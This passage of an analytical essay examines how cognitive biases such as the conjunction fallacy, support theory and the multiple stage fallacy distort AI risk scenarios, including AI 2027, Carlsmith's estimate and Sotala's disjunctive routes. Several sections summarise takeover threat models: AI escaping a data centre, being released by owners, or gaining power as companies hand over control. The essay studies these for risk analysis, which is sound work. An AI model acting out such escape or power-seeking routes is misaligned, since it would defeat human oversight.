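A more practical version of the same idea comes from research on the planning fallacy, the tendency to underestimate how long tasks will take. In *If You Don't Want to Be Late, Enumerate*, Justin Kruger and Matt Evans (2004) asked people to predict how long they would need for everyday tasks such as formatting a document, preparing food or getting ready for a date. Participants who first listed the parts of the task, which psychologists call unpacking, gave longer and less biased estimates. Unpacking made more difference for tasks with many parts.

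Unpacking works here because every part of the job takes time. People usually underestimate how long a job will take, and remembering a forgotten part, such as the references when formatting a document, can only lengthen the estimate. This benefit carries over well to scenario writing. A writer who lists what a verified pause requires will find equipment to design, build and install, and will set a later date for the treaty. Estimates of an event's likelihood are different, because naming the event's parts can make people rate it as more probable.

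In a premortem, a method popularised by the psychologist Gary Klein, a team imagines that its plan has already failed completely, and each member explains why. Klein justified this by citing a 1989 experiment by Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington on what they called prospective hindsight, which means imagining that an event has already happened. In Klein's account, quoted in *The premortem*, prospective hindsight increased people's ability to correctly identify the reasons for future outcomes by 30 percent. The word "correctly" is suspect because an imagined failure has no actual causes to check the reasons against.

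There is better evidence that premortems lower confidence. *The premortem* summarises an experiment by Beth Veinott, Klein and Sterling Wiggins (2010), in which 178 students assessed a plan for a lockdown during an outbreak of H1N1 influenza, using one of five methods. The premortem, in which students imagined that the plan had failed, reduced their confidence about twice as much as listing pros and cons, or cons alone. The students then proposed solutions, and confidence recovered most in the premortem group. The ratings don't measure whether the solutions would have worked, so the students may have regained confidence without good reason.

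In *Premortem*, Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott (2020) compared imagined failure with imagined success. They gave 53 students a plan for responding to a security breach at a university. One group imagined that the plan had failed and explained why, another did the same for success, and a control group did an unrelated task. Only the group that imagined failure had a drop in confidence that differed from the control group's.

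This result casts some doubt on scenario scrutiny, where the story is also one of success, because explaining an imagined success did not make these students noticeably more critical of the plan. However, the groups were small, and the students gave reasons for success without having to build a chain of events in which every actor followed its own interests. Even so, a scenario writer could easily spend an hour on the opposite assignment, supposing that the treaty collapsed in its second year and explaining how.

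### What happens when there is no right answer

Rozenblit and Keil asked participants to rate their knowledge of how things such as can openers work. According to Ylikoski (2009), in *The Illusion of Depth of Understanding in Science*, participants rated their knowledge again after writing an explanation, after answering a diagnostic question and after reading an expert's account, and their ratings dropped at each stage. Writing an explanation had evidently left some of the illusion of understanding in place, and outside checks removed more of it. Someone writing an AI scenario set in 2032 can't compare it with an expert's account of that year, because none exists yet.

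Without that check, the exercise is better at exposing gaps in knowledge than errors. Someone who has no idea what holds a zipper's teeth together will notice when they reach that sentence, but someone who has the wrong idea will write it down and carry on. Similarly, the writer of a scenario has a fair chance of noticing that it doesn't explain who inspects the data centres, but is less likely to notice a mistaken belief about how Chinese leaders would respond to inspections, because the paragraph will still read smoothly.

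Ylikoski argues that it is harder for scientists than for the participants in Keil's experiments to know when they have explained enough, because scientists have no correct expert answer to compare their explanations with and the standards for a good explanation are unclear. Scenario writers have the same difficulties, and they also cannot run experiments on the future.

But some steps are easier to check than others. Engineers know roughly how long a data centre takes to build, and lawyers know how the US Senate ratifies a treaty. For steps like these, a scenario writer is in much the same position as someone explaining a zipper, and can look up the answer afterwards. The missing inspection technology in *AI 2040* was a gap of this sort. The experiments on devices offer much less support when the question is whether either government would want the inspections.

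In *Uncovering Illusions of Understanding*, Heck (2026) recommends that scientists use preregistration and formal modelling to find the limits of their own explanations. For a scenario writer, publishing a dated prediction works somewhat like preregistering a hypothesis, although the result may arrive years too late to help with the policy. Building a formal model requires the writer to supply quantities that prose can leave out, such as how many electricians a town needs once its accountants have retrained.

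Scenario writers also depend on other people's knowledge. A story about superintelligence may involve chip manufacturing, espionage and treaty law, and few people understand all three. Wilson describes research in which participants rated their own understanding of made-up phenomena more highly when told that scientists understood the phenomena. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* suggests that search engines and AI systems may have a similar effect, because people feel they know whatever they can easily look up. A writer who asks a chatbot for the missing step in a scenario may get a better one, but skips trying to explain it themselves. In the experiments, trying to explain something lowered people's confidence more than copying out someone else's explanation did.

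## How detail makes a story seem more likely than it is

People who explain how a zipper works become less sure that they understand it, but people who explain how an event could come about tend to become more confident that it will happen. The first effect concerns understanding and the second concerns likelihood, so a scenario writer can experience both. Someone who has spent a month on a story about an American-Chinese treaty may finish it with new doubts about how the inspections would work and fewer doubts that there will be a treaty.

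### Imagining and explaining an event

Before the 1976 American presidential election, John Carroll asked some people to imagine Gerald Ford winning and others to imagine Jimmy Carter winning. Each group then rated its imagined winner's chances higher than the other group did, although neither had learned anything new about the candidates (*The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, 1978).

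Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky (1982) named the habit behind this effect in *The Simulation Heuristic*. People judge how likely an event is by imagining a story and noticing how easily it leads to the event. In one of their examples, two travellers reach the airport half an hour after their flights were due to leave. One flight left on time, and the other was delayed and left five minutes ago. When asked which traveller would be more upset, 96 percent of people chose the one who had missed the delayed flight. Both travellers had expected to miss their flights and both did, but it is easier to imagine arriving five minutes earlier than thirty.

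Kahneman and Tversky concluded that people overestimate the likelihood of an event when they can find one good story for it, and underestimate the likelihood of an event that could happen in many ways, each of them unlikely. A coup planned by a superintelligence makes a much better story than a slow loss of control through thousands of separate business decisions, but that isn't evidence about which is more likely.

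Difficulty imagining an event makes it seem less likely. Sherman, Cialdini and colleagues (1985), in *Imagining Can Heighten or Lower the Perceived Likelihood of Contracting a Disease*, told students about an invented illness. Students who had to imagine familiar symptoms, such as headaches and muscle aches, came to think they were more likely to catch it, while those who had to imagine obscure ones, such as an inflamed liver, came to think they were less likely to.

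Detail may affect writers and readers of scenarios differently. Kokotajlo struggled with many steps of his 2021 story and came away humbled, but his readers saw only the finished text. Scott Alexander's rewrites of *AI 2027* were meant to make it more engaging, Kokotajlo told Sun in *forecasts vs. fiction (ft. daniel kokotajlo)*. They did not change the evidence for the events, but they presumably made the events easier to picture.

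Explaining an event has much the same effect as imagining it. In *Social Explanation and Social Expectation*, Ross, Lepper and colleagues (1977) gave people the case history of a psychiatric patient and asked them to explain something the patient later did, such as committing suicide or running for office. People still rated the event they had explained as more likely after learning that the researchers had made it up. So did people who knew from the start that the event was hypothetical.

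Derek Koehler (1991) reviewed experiments of this kind in *Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment*. In his account, a person who explains a possibility has to treat it as true for a while. They see the problem in its terms, read ambiguous evidence as fitting it, and look for more evidence that supports it. When they later consider whether it is true, they don't fully undo these effects. A writer following Step 2 of the AI Futures Project's procedure has to adopt the same state of mind, treating each finished period as settled, and a long scenario keeps them in it for months.

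### Rating a story above one of its parts

In July 1982, Tversky and Kahneman gave a questionnaire to 115 professional forecasters at a congress in Istanbul. Some estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Others estimated the probability of a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by the same suspension. The geometric mean of the estimates was 0.14 percent for the suspension alone and 0.47 percent for the invasion and suspension together.

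A combination of events cannot be more probable than any one of them, because every future that contains the combination also contains each event. Rating the combination as more likely is called the conjunction fallacy, which Tversky and Kahneman (1983) described in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*. Students who estimated the chances of natural disasters gave a California earthquake that caused a deadly flood an average of 3.1 percent, but gave a deadly flood anywhere in North America, from any cause, only 2.2 percent.

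In both cases the added event supplies a cause. A suspension of relations is hard to picture without a reason, such as an invasion of Poland. Stepwise scenarios add such causes on purpose, so a well-made one should be especially likely to produce the error.

The result can also be interpreted more favorably to scenarios. Different forecasters answered the two questions, so no individual contradicted themselves, and the comparison can't show which average was wrong. Perhaps those who saw the bare question had not thought of Poland and set their figure too low. In that case the others were reminded of a real possibility by reading the story, which is what Kahn wanted scenarios to do. But a forecaster who accepts this has to raise their estimate for the suspension and still give the story a lower one.

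### Splitting a possibility into named parts

Tversky and Koehler (1994) built a general account of such judgments in *Support Theory*. They proposed that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, and that two descriptions of the same event can get different ones. Each description A has some amount of support, s(A), which is the strength of the evidence that comes to mind for it. The judged probability of A against its alternative B is

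P(A, B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B)).

Suppose A can happen in two ways, A₁ and A₂. Naming them brings more evidence to mind, so the support for the broad description is usually smaller than the support for its parts added together:

s(A) ≤ s(A₁) + s(A₂).

Tversky and Koehler asked Stanford students how likely it was that a randomly chosen death in the United States had a given cause. They divided natural causes into heart disease, cancer and other natural causes, and unnatural causes into accident, homicide and other unnatural causes.

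| | Judged as one category | Sum of the three parts | Actual share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural causes | 58% | 73% | 92% |
| Unnatural causes | 32% | 53% | 8% |

The six parts add up to 126 percent. Unpacking moved the estimate for natural deaths closer to the truth and the estimate for unnatural deaths further from it. It raises the estimate for whatever a person unpacks, which helps only when the original estimate was too low.

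Experience does not remove the effect. Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995), in *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, described a heart-attack patient to doctors in Tel Aviv and asked how likely each of four outcomes was. The average estimates were 14 percent for dying in hospital, 26 percent for leaving hospital but dying within a year, 55 percent for living between one and ten years, and 69 percent for living more than ten years. Exactly one of these had to happen, so the estimates should have totaled 100 percent, but they totaled 164 percent.

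### Specialists on the past and the future

Philip Tetlock and Richard Ned Lebow tested whether unpacking changes what specialists think about their own subject. In *Poking Counterfactual Holes in Covering Laws* (2001), they asked experts on international relations about the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. For successive days of the crisis, the experts estimated how likely it was by then to end peacefully and how likely it was to end in some more violent way. The two estimates for any given day should add up to 100 percent.

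Before answering, some of the experts divided the violent endings into smaller classes by whether deaths were few or many, whether fighting stayed in one region or spread, and whether the war was conventional or nuclear. These experts gave the violent endings a higher total probability than the others did, and judged them still possible until later in the crisis. They did not lower their estimates for peace enough to offset this, so their totals exceeded 100 percent. A similar exercise on the rise of Western power, with alternatives such as a dominant China, produced the same pattern.

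Once people know how a crisis ended, they tend to feel that it had to end that way. Unpacking the alternatives helps by weakening that feeling, but Tetlock and Lebow's experts overcorrected, going from neglecting the alternatives to believing in too many of them at once. The experts who had scored as most comfortable with ambiguity overcorrected the most, while those who preferred firm answers changed their estimates less.

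In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), Tetlock reported the same effect in forecasts. He divided his experts into hedgehogs, who explain most events with one big idea, and foxes, who draw on many small ones and change their minds more readily. Foxes were usually the better forecasters. He then had experts work through scenarios for the future of Canada, including the secession of Quebec, and for the future of Japan. The foxes found most of the stories partly believable and raised their estimates for one after another, until their probabilities added up to well over one. Hedgehogs were less affected because they dismissed any story that contradicted their theory. The exercise also made the foxes less accurate, because many of the scenarios described dramatic changes and some of these, such as Quebec's secession, did not happen.

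The people who write AI scenarios for pleasure, run tabletop exercises and invite strangers to criticise their drafts are mostly foxes in Tetlock's sense, or want to be. If Tetlock's result carries over to them, the open-mindedness that helps them notice possibilities also leads them to overestimate how likely those possibilities are.

### Why several scenarios can still help

In *Multiple Scenario Development* (1993), Paul Schoemaker found that working with several contrasting scenarios led business students to give wider ranges around their estimates of uncertain quantities. Wider ranges are usually an improvement because people tend to make them too narrow. When Marc Alpert and Howard Raiffa asked people for ranges they were 98 percent sure of, the true value fell outside about 43 percent of the time. Schoemaker acknowledged that vivid stories seem more likely than they are, but proposed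 using this bias to counter overconfidence. An unlikely future that feels plausible can lead a manager to take the edges of the range seriously.

His result and Tetlock's are compatible because the two men asked people for different things. Someone who is sure that AI will match human experts between 2027 and 2030 might read the five futures from the Centre for Future Generations, which include a new AI winter, and extend that range to 2050, which is probably an improvement. If the same reader then estimates the probability of each future separately, the estimates may well add up to 150 percent. Contrasting scenarios are therefore a good way to widen a forecast that is too narrow, but they don't help people judge how probable any one scenario is.

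### The charge against *AI 2027*

The best-known version of this objection to an AI scenario came from Jessica Dai and Saffron Huang, in Reboot's *The Future is Constructed, Not Predicted*. Huang, who researches the effects of AI on society at Anthropic, complained that *AI 2027* makes its near-term events look basically inevitable. The curves rise smoothly and the story is coherent, so a sceptical reader can't tell which claims rest on research and which are there for the story. She also objected to a chart whose error bars, if drawn, would have filled the whole chart. If the uncertainty is that large, she said, "why anchor us on this line?" Telling readers about the wide margins afterwards does little good once they have the line in mind.

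Dai had learned to distrust such chains in school debating. One team would argue that failing to pass some law would lead to human extinction, citing research for every link, and the other would argue just as carefully that passing it would. Good evidence for each link did not make either story true.

According to Sun's summary, Ben Recht holds that forecasts and expert surveys mix evidence with advocacy because the people who frame them do so to advance their own goals. Sun doubted this account of their motives, since the forecasters had published claims with specific dates that would embarrass them if wrong, and she did not suppose that they wanted everyone to die. The effect found in the experiments on imagination does not depend on bad motives, so a sincere writer can also make a story seem more likely than it is.

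A computational physicist who writes as titotal attacked the numbers behind the story in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (2025). The timelines model uses a measure called the time horizon. This is the length of the tasks, timed by how long they take a skilled human, that an AI system completes 80 percent of the time. The model begins with a horizon of 15 minutes. In the version that titotal criticised most, the first doubling takes 4.5 months and each later one takes 10 percent less time than the one before. The time needed for infinitely many doublings is then

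4.5 + 4.05 + 3.645 + … = 4.5 / 0.1 = 45 months.

The curve therefore reaches an infinite time horizon in under four years whatever time horizon it starts from, even a billionth of a second. *AI 2027* gave this type of curve about a 40 percent chance of being right.

To show how little the data constrain the forecast, titotal drew six curves. Each arguably fits the record if one accepts plausible reasons for ignoring some points. The table gives the date at which each curve reaches the superhuman coder. One of *AI 2027*'s forecasters put the time horizon needed for a superhuman coder at six weeks, and Lifland put it at ten years.

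| Assumption | Six-week threshold | Ten-year threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Each doubling takes 20 percent less time | mid-2026 | mid-2026 |
| *AI 2027*'s accelerating curve | mid-2026 | end of 2026 |
| The fast pace of 2024–25 continues | mid-2027 | mid-2029 |
| Growth speeds up gently | mid-2029 | mid-2031 |
| The long-run pace continues | 2031 | 2035 |
| Progress levels off | never | never |

Titotal did not endorse any of these curves or think them equally likely. Titotal has written speculative stories and did not object to them in general, but did object to "stapling them" to rough models that readers then mistake for rigorous research. Like the invasion of Poland in the forecasters' questionnaire, a chart gives readers a reason to believe the outcome without making it more likely.

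Lifland, replying for himself and Kokotajlo, conceded several errors and paid titotal a $500 bounty, but defended the main conclusion. He argued that some relevant factors have no data yet, but forecasters should still estimate them. His revised model put the median date for superhuman coders at 2029 or 2030, depending on the method, with a 25 to 40 percent chance by the end of 2027. One reader in the discussion thought it was better to treat the model as a check that the story did not obviously break with existing trends, which is a reasonable use but a much weaker one than deriving the date.

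None of the critics measured how the scenario affected its readers. Kokotajlo thinks most readers understand it as a best guess, but he didn't measure this either. The laboratory results suggest that the critics are right about the direction of the effect, but its size is unknown. Collecting readers' estimates before and after they read the story would be an easy way to measure it.

### Whether more branches reduce the illusion

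When Sun put the objection to him, Kokotajlo agreed with its premise. He said that each added claim makes a story less likely, and that the probability of "literally this scenario happening is extremely small". His remedy was to write more scenarios, because people who see a whole tree of them will not mistake one branch for what will happen. *AI 2027* already had two endings, and his team was working on two more branches.

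Schoemaker's experiments give this reply some support, and Tetlock's make trouble for it. Take a reader who begins by giving a 30 percent chance to superhuman AI in this decade. They read the ending in which the race continues and give it 25 percent. Then they read the slowdown ending and give it 20 percent. Both endings grow out of the same 2027, in which AI has taken over AI research, so the reader has now given that 2027 at least 45 percent. They are less certain about how the story ends and more certain about everything before the fork. (The figures are invented, but the students' estimates for causes of death rose in the same way.)

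The point at which a scenario branches therefore matters. A scenario that branches only after the takeoff has begun describes one kind of future in detail and leaves the rest lumped together. An earlier branch in 2026, where progress stalls for lack of data or money, would describe the alternative in detail too. Huang made a related complaint about the branch in *AI 2027*, where an oversight committee's vote of 6–4 or 4–6 decides between human extinction and the settlement of the galaxy. Two endings that far apart look like the full range of outcomes, but they leave out every less dramatic future.

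Dai and Huang also wanted more branches. They imagined a version in which readers choose their own path and see where different decisions lead, perhaps with AI generating thousands of scenarios. This would answer their complaint that *AI 2027* hides the points at which people could act, but it would not show how likely each outcome is. If 7,000 of 10,000 generated stories ended in disaster, the 70 percent would only measure how often the program writes such endings. A Reboot editor acknowledges in a note that such a collection would not be a distribution in the mathematical sense.

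In a footnote to its essay on scenario scrutiny, the AI Futures Project cites the simulation heuristic and warns that authors may overestimate the likelihood of a future they have written out in painstaking detail. Writing more scenarios corrects the bias towards any one future, but it does not correct the inflated estimate of their combined likelihood.

### Corrections a writer can make

The easiest correction is to make the branches' probabilities add up to 100 percent. The branches must not overlap, and the list must include one branch that covers every outcome the others leave out. The Centre for Future Generations' five futures need a sixth to cover the combinations that the team discarded. If the first estimates total more than 100 percent, the writer can divide each by the total. The Tel Aviv doctors' 14, 26, 55 and 69 percent would become roughly 9, 16, 34 and 42 percent, which add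 up to 101 because of rounding.

Rescaling probabilities to total 100 percent can still favor the possibility described in more detail. In support theory's formula, suppose possibilities A and B each have a support of 1, so a reader gives each 50 percent. If unpacking A alone raises its support to 1.5, the reader gives A 1.5 / 2.5, or 60 percent, and B 40 percent. The total is still 100, but A has gained ten points only because its description is longer. The writer should therefore divide both sides in similar detail, or fix the total for the broad possibility before anyone reads a story about it. A reader who gives superhuman AI in this decade 30 percent would then divide those 30 points among all the scenarios in which it happens. Real evidence in a scenario could still raise the 30, but the reader would have to say what the evidence was.

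Explaining a rival outcome also helps. In *Multiple Explanation*, Edward Hirt and Keith Markman (1995) found that people who explained one outcome and then another became less attached to the first. The second outcome did not have to be the opposite of the first, but people had to find it plausible. Adding a paragraph about an AI winter will therefore do little to loosen a writer's attachment to the original scenario if the writer doesn't believe an AI winter could happen.

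People are less likely to rate a combination of events above one of its parts when they are asked for counts instead of percentages. When Tversky and Kahneman asked what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one, 65 percent of respondents gave the combination the higher figure. When they asked how many out of 100 men, only 25 percent did. A reviewer can similarly ask how many of 100 possible futures contain a signed treaty by 2029, and how many of those also contain working inspections. Counting makes it easier to see that the second number cannot be larger than the first. The reviewer can extend this to a whole scenario by multiplying the conditional probabilities of its steps.

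The writer could give these probabilities without interrupting the story by putting a short table before the first chapter. It would list the probability of each branch and of all the outcomes the story doesn't cover. Readers would then see the writer's estimates before the story influenced their own.

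## The probability of one path and of many paths

A writer who gives each step of a scenario a probability can work out how likely the whole story is. The ending is usually much more likely than the whole story, because other events could also lead to it.

### One chain and several routes

The probability of a chain of events is the product of the conditional probabilities of its steps. For three steps,

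P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B | A) × P(C | A and B),

where the bar means "given". Ten steps that each have a 90 percent chance, given the ones before, have a joint probability of 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 percent. A reader could therefore find every step of a story very likely and still be right to bet against the story. An argument that needs all ten steps is conjunctive.

A disjunctive argument needs only one of several paths to occur. The probability that at least one occurs is 1 minus the probability that none does. For five independent paths at 10 percent each, that is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41 percent. If a single cause makes all five occur together or not at all, the probability is only 10 percent.

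Adding the five figures to get 50 percent would be wrong in both cases, because it counts some futures more than once. *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios* (Sotala, 2016) describes four ways AI systems could gain a decisive advantage over humans and notes that they can overlap. For example, an AI that had gradually acquired a lot of power might then find a way to make itself far more powerful.

Take the claim that China will match the best American model within a year of its completion. *AI 2027* gets there by theft, and as a chain the theft might look like this (the figures are invented):

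- China has enough chips to run such a model on a large scale: 40 percent.
- Given the chips, its intelligence agencies try to steal the weights: 90 percent.
- Given the attempt, they get the file out: 70 percent.
- Given the file, Chinese engineers get the copy working in time: 80 percent.

The product, about 20 percent, is the probability of this one path, and China could also catch up in other ways. Someone who finds the theft vivid may mistake the 20 percent for China's whole chance of catching up, while someone who thinks the servers are too well guarded may conclude too quickly that China will stay behind.

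China could also hire engineers who know the methods, or work the methods out from published research. Suppose that if China gets the chips, each of the three routes has a 50 percent chance of working, independently of the others. With a 40 percent chance of getting the chips, each route has a 20 percent chance overall. Treating the routes as fully independent gives a 1 − 0.8³, or 49 percent, chance that at least one works. The correct figure is 0.4 × (1 − 0.5³), or 35 percent, because all three routes fail without the chips. With ten such routes, the mistaken figure would be 89 percent, while the correct one could not exceed 40 percent, the chance of getting the chips.

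The shared step also matters for policy. Perfect security at the American company would prevent the theft and lower the total probability from 35 percent to 30 percent. Halving the chance that China has the chips, which every path requires, would lower it to about 18 percent.

### Carlsmith's six premises

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) argued for catastrophe by 2070 from a set of premises that must all be true, and gave a probability for each. The argument concerns AI systems that beat the best humans at tasks that give power, such as scientific research or military strategy, and that make plans and understand how gaining power would help those plans.

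| Premise | Probability, given the earlier premises | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that would never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| Some deployed systems do seek power, causing over $1 trillion in damage | 65% | 14% |
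| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| The loss is an existential catastrophe, one that destroys humanity's long-term potential | 95% | 5.1% |

In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his overall estimate from 5 percent to more than 10 percent. He had never held the original figure firmly. When he tried low and high values for the premises, the result ranged from about 1 to 40 percent, and his central estimate moved between 1 and 10 percent, depending partly on his mood.

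He also described what could go wrong with the method. People may fail to imagine how much they would change their minds if the earlier premises turned out to be true. They may hesitate to give any premise a very high probability, so each extra premise lowers the total. And a catastrophe could happen even if one premise is false, for example if somebody built a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity, so he called his result a lower bound.

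As a check, Carlsmith compressed the argument into three premises with probabilities of 65, 35 and 20 percent, which again multiply to about 5 percent. This is weak confirmation, because he had tried to keep his figures consistent across the versions and was already used to thinking in terms of the original six premises. He also noted that a short argument can leave necessary steps implicit.

### The multiple stage fallacy

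In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to pass to win the Republican presidential nomination. He gave Trump a 50 percent chance of passing each one, which made his overall chance about 2 percent. During the primaries, Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of MIRI, used this as his example of a common mistake. Trump had passed four stages by then. At 50 percent each, the remaining two would have left him with a 25 percent chance, but prediction markets put his chance at 74 percent.

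Yudkowsky, in *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, says the fallacy usually has three sources. People multiply the probabilities each stage seems to have at the outset, instead of estimating each one on the assumption that all the earlier stages happened. They give middling probabilities to everything, so a long enough list of stages can make any event look impossible. And they forget that the event may happen without one of the stages. He had previously called it the "conjunction fallacy fallacy", because people make it while trying not to overestimate the probability of a detailed story.

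A small model, again with invented numbers, shows how much the conditioning can matter. Suppose there was a 20 percent chance that Trump was an exceptional candidate, who would pass any stage with probability 0.9, and an 80 percent chance that he was an ordinary one, who would pass with probability 0.4. Before the race each stage has a probability of

0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.5,

which is Silver's figure. But the chance of passing all six is

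0.2 × 0.9⁶ + 0.8 × 0.4⁶ ≈ 0.11,

about seven times what multiplying six halves gives. After four successes he is very probably the exceptional candidate, and his chance of passing the last two stages is 72 percent, close to the markets' figure.

A scenario writer who treats each finished period as settled is trying to condition in this way. Yudkowsky warns that this is hard to do fully, because people change their minds much less when they imagine a surprising success than when they see one.

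Some readers of his post disliked the word "fallacy". The product rule is a theorem, and breaking an event into stages is an error only if the person gets the stages or their probabilities wrong. One commenter had taken part in the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament, and recalled that its best forecasters used the technique all the time. van Gelder (2016), in *the multi stage fallacy and the 10 lock problem*, discusses the opposite mistake, an apparent tendency not to multiply at all when the events in a chain are independent, and suggests that Yudkowsky's analysis may help explain it. In everyday life, someone who has got through five stages is often good at whatever the sixth requires, but a burglar who has guessed the code of one lock has learned nothing about the next.

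Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's colleague at MIRI, accused Carlsmith of the fallacy in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. He argued that if people try to look reasonably uncertain about each of *n* steps, their answer will drift towards 1 in 2ⁿ whatever the subject. That is about 1.6 percent for six steps and 12.5 percent for three, and Carlsmith's estimate was 5 percent. Soares's own figures for the three-premise version were 85, 95 and 95 percent, which multiply to 77 percent. When he tried the six-premise version, the finer division lowered his estimate by eight points, to about 69 percent, even though he was on guard against the bias.

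Eight points is small compared with the 72 that separated Carlsmith and Soares. Most of that gap comes from their estimates for the premises, so they would have disagreed about the risk however many steps the argument had. Carlsmith gave 35 percent to the claim that safe systems would be much harder to build than dangerous but attractive ones, and Soares gave it 95. Their estimates that such systems would then cause a catastrophe were 20 and 95 percent.

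Carlsmith replied that some claims do require many things to happen. His example was a prediction that somebody will win the lottery and soon afterwards be struck by lightning while a shark is eating them. Where a hidden factor links the steps, he wanted to make it a separate premise, as the model above does with the quality of the candidate. For AI, he suggested that this factor could be a fast takeoff or a generally incompetent civilization. He doubted that everything was linked, though, since the difficulty of alignment has little to do with when powerful AI arrives. It seems right that anyone who says multiplying gives too low a figure should be able to explain what links the steps.

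### Many routes to the same end

Missing routes are a separate problem that more careful multiplication does not fix. Gwern, in *Technology Forecasting*, argues that critics of a new technology often find a flaw in one design and declare the goal impossible. A critic could have proved that the Wright brothers' machine would never fly like a bird, but people would still have flown. The Manhattan Project simultaneously pursued several formidably difficult ways of producing material for a bomb, and needed only one to work.

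*Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”* (Sotala, 2018) applies this reasoning to AI. In the usual story, a research group builds an AI that becomes superintelligent, escapes and takes over the world. One fair complaint about this story is that it has too many specific details. Sotala replaced it with a table of alternatives. An AI might escape, or its owners might release it for profit, to commit a crime, on ethical grounds, out of desperation or because they wrongly think it safe. There might be one such AI or many, and a catastrophe might require superintelligence or only great skill at something like cyberwarfare.

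He combined these into four example stories. In one, companies and governments hand over more and more decisions to AI because it benefits them. In another, many weak systems attack early, each fearing that a stronger rival will move first. In a third, Google follows the suggestions of a strategy AI that is officially just an adviser. Proof that no AI could break out of a secure data centre would rule out the classic takeover, but not the stories in which companies willingly hand over control.

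All of these stories require AI systems whose goals conflict with people's. In Carlsmith's terms, Sotala's routes raise the probability that power-seeking systems would disempower humanity (the fifth premise), but not the probability that anyone deploys such systems. If they raised the fifth premise from 40 percent to certainty, Carlsmith's overall estimate would go from 5 percent to about 13 percent. A much higher estimate would require arguing that the earlier premises are more likely.

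Soares argues in *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)* (2022) that there are many paths to ruin because survival has many requirements. A leading organization must have enough time and a workable plan, researchers must notice every lethal problem in advance, and managers must be able to tell real solutions from fake ones under pressure. Failure at any of these could be fatal, and he put the chance of ruin in our lifetimes above 90 percent.

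He anticipated the objection that he was now committing the same fallacy in reverse. He agreed that the requirements are correlated, because a civilization competent enough to meet one would probably meet others. He also accepted that no list of further problems could push the chance of survival below the chance that he was wrong about humanity's competence. He thought that chance was small, citing the American government's response to COVID-19, which included a ban on private testing. His list therefore supports his conclusion less than its length suggests, because much of his confidence depends on a single judgment about competence, and he says the argument could fail if that judgment is wrong.

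Titotal objected in a comment that the post left out the premise that an early rogue AI would be sure to win. Rob Bensinger, who had helped edit the post, answered with the example of AlphaGo Zero, which surpassed some 2,500 years of human thinking about the board game Go after roughly three days of playing against itself. He conceded that this was only a hint, not proof, that machines would do the same in sciences that depend on physical data.

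*Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* describes how a list of routes to an event can mislead. Suppose an event can happen in ten mutually exclusive ways, each with a 3 percent chance, and someone estimates each at 6 percent. The total rises from 30 to 60 percent, though no single estimate looks unreasonable. In practice people seldom write out the sum. They say the case is disjunctive and leave the listener to imagine many routes.

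Critics can fairly answer that an argument from many possible paths is only as strong as the paths somebody can spell out. Carlsmith had tried to do this, and told Soares that the stories got harder to tell once he removed nanotechnology, biotechnology and unlimited hacking. Persuasion, economic success and the seizure of ordinary weapons gave him less easy routes to world domination. But he added that routes nobody can think of yet were plausibly the largest category. He may be right, since a much cleverer opponent would presumably find some. But nobody can check an unnamed route for a missing step, so its probability has to come from a general argument about what intelligence can do. People who doubt that argument have no reason to be persuaded by the number of routes.

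### Predicting the end without the path

Yudkowsky and Soares make such an argument in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), where they distinguish hard calls from easy calls. It is easy to predict that a particular lottery ticket will lose, though nobody can predict the winning numbers. An ice cube in a glass of hot water will melt, though nobody can follow each molecule. They think it is similarly easy to predict that a superintelligence would defeat humanity, though nobody can say how. Quirk quotes the passage at length in *Is It Cringe To Believe AI Will Kill Us All?*

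The comparison is sound to the extent that an ending can be much more predictable than any path to it. But in both examples people know why nearly all the paths end the same way. They can count the possible tickets, and physics explains how heat flows. Chess is a closer comparison. Anyone can predict that the chess program Stockfish will beat an amateur without being able to predict its moves. A long record of games supports that prediction, but there is no such record for superintelligence.

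The book has to supply the reason separately, by arguing that developers grow AI systems without understanding them, that such systems end up with goals nobody intended, and that a superintelligence could overcome human opposition. If all of this is true, the exact route to extinction hardly matters. But many of the routes depend on the claim about goals and would be ruled out if it were false. Quirk accepts that a superintelligence could defeat humanity but is less convinced that it would choose to, so he doubts an assumption that nearly all the book's paths share. He still thinks nobody should build a superintelligence, since even a 10 percent chance would be too high.

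The middle part of the book tells a story about an AI called Sable that ends in human extinction. *Resources for Part II*, from the book's online supplement, says the story is not a prediction, and *Why did you pick this setup?* describes it as one arbitrary route among many. The authors say their case rests on the arguments in the first part. Quirk worried that readers who found fault with a detail of the story would think they had refuted the whole book. By the same reasoning, readers who found the story convincing should not become much more confident in the book's conclusion.

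Yudkowsky and Soares invite anyone unpersuaded to write an equally detailed story. In their experience, optimistic stories tend to make the AI unrealistically easy to align or unrealistically powerless. The exercise is useful because it shows which assumption an optimistic reader depends on. It can't confirm that the assumption is unrealistic, because Yudkowsky and Soares judge realism by the arguments the reader already doubts.

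### What one story can test

A single story can show that at least one path to harm exists. One path without an impossible step is enough to refute the claim that software confined to a data centre could never harm anyone. But the story gives only a lower bound on how likely the harm is, and for a detailed scenario that bound is very low. For example, a hundred steps that are each 95 percent likely have a joint probability of 0.6 percent.

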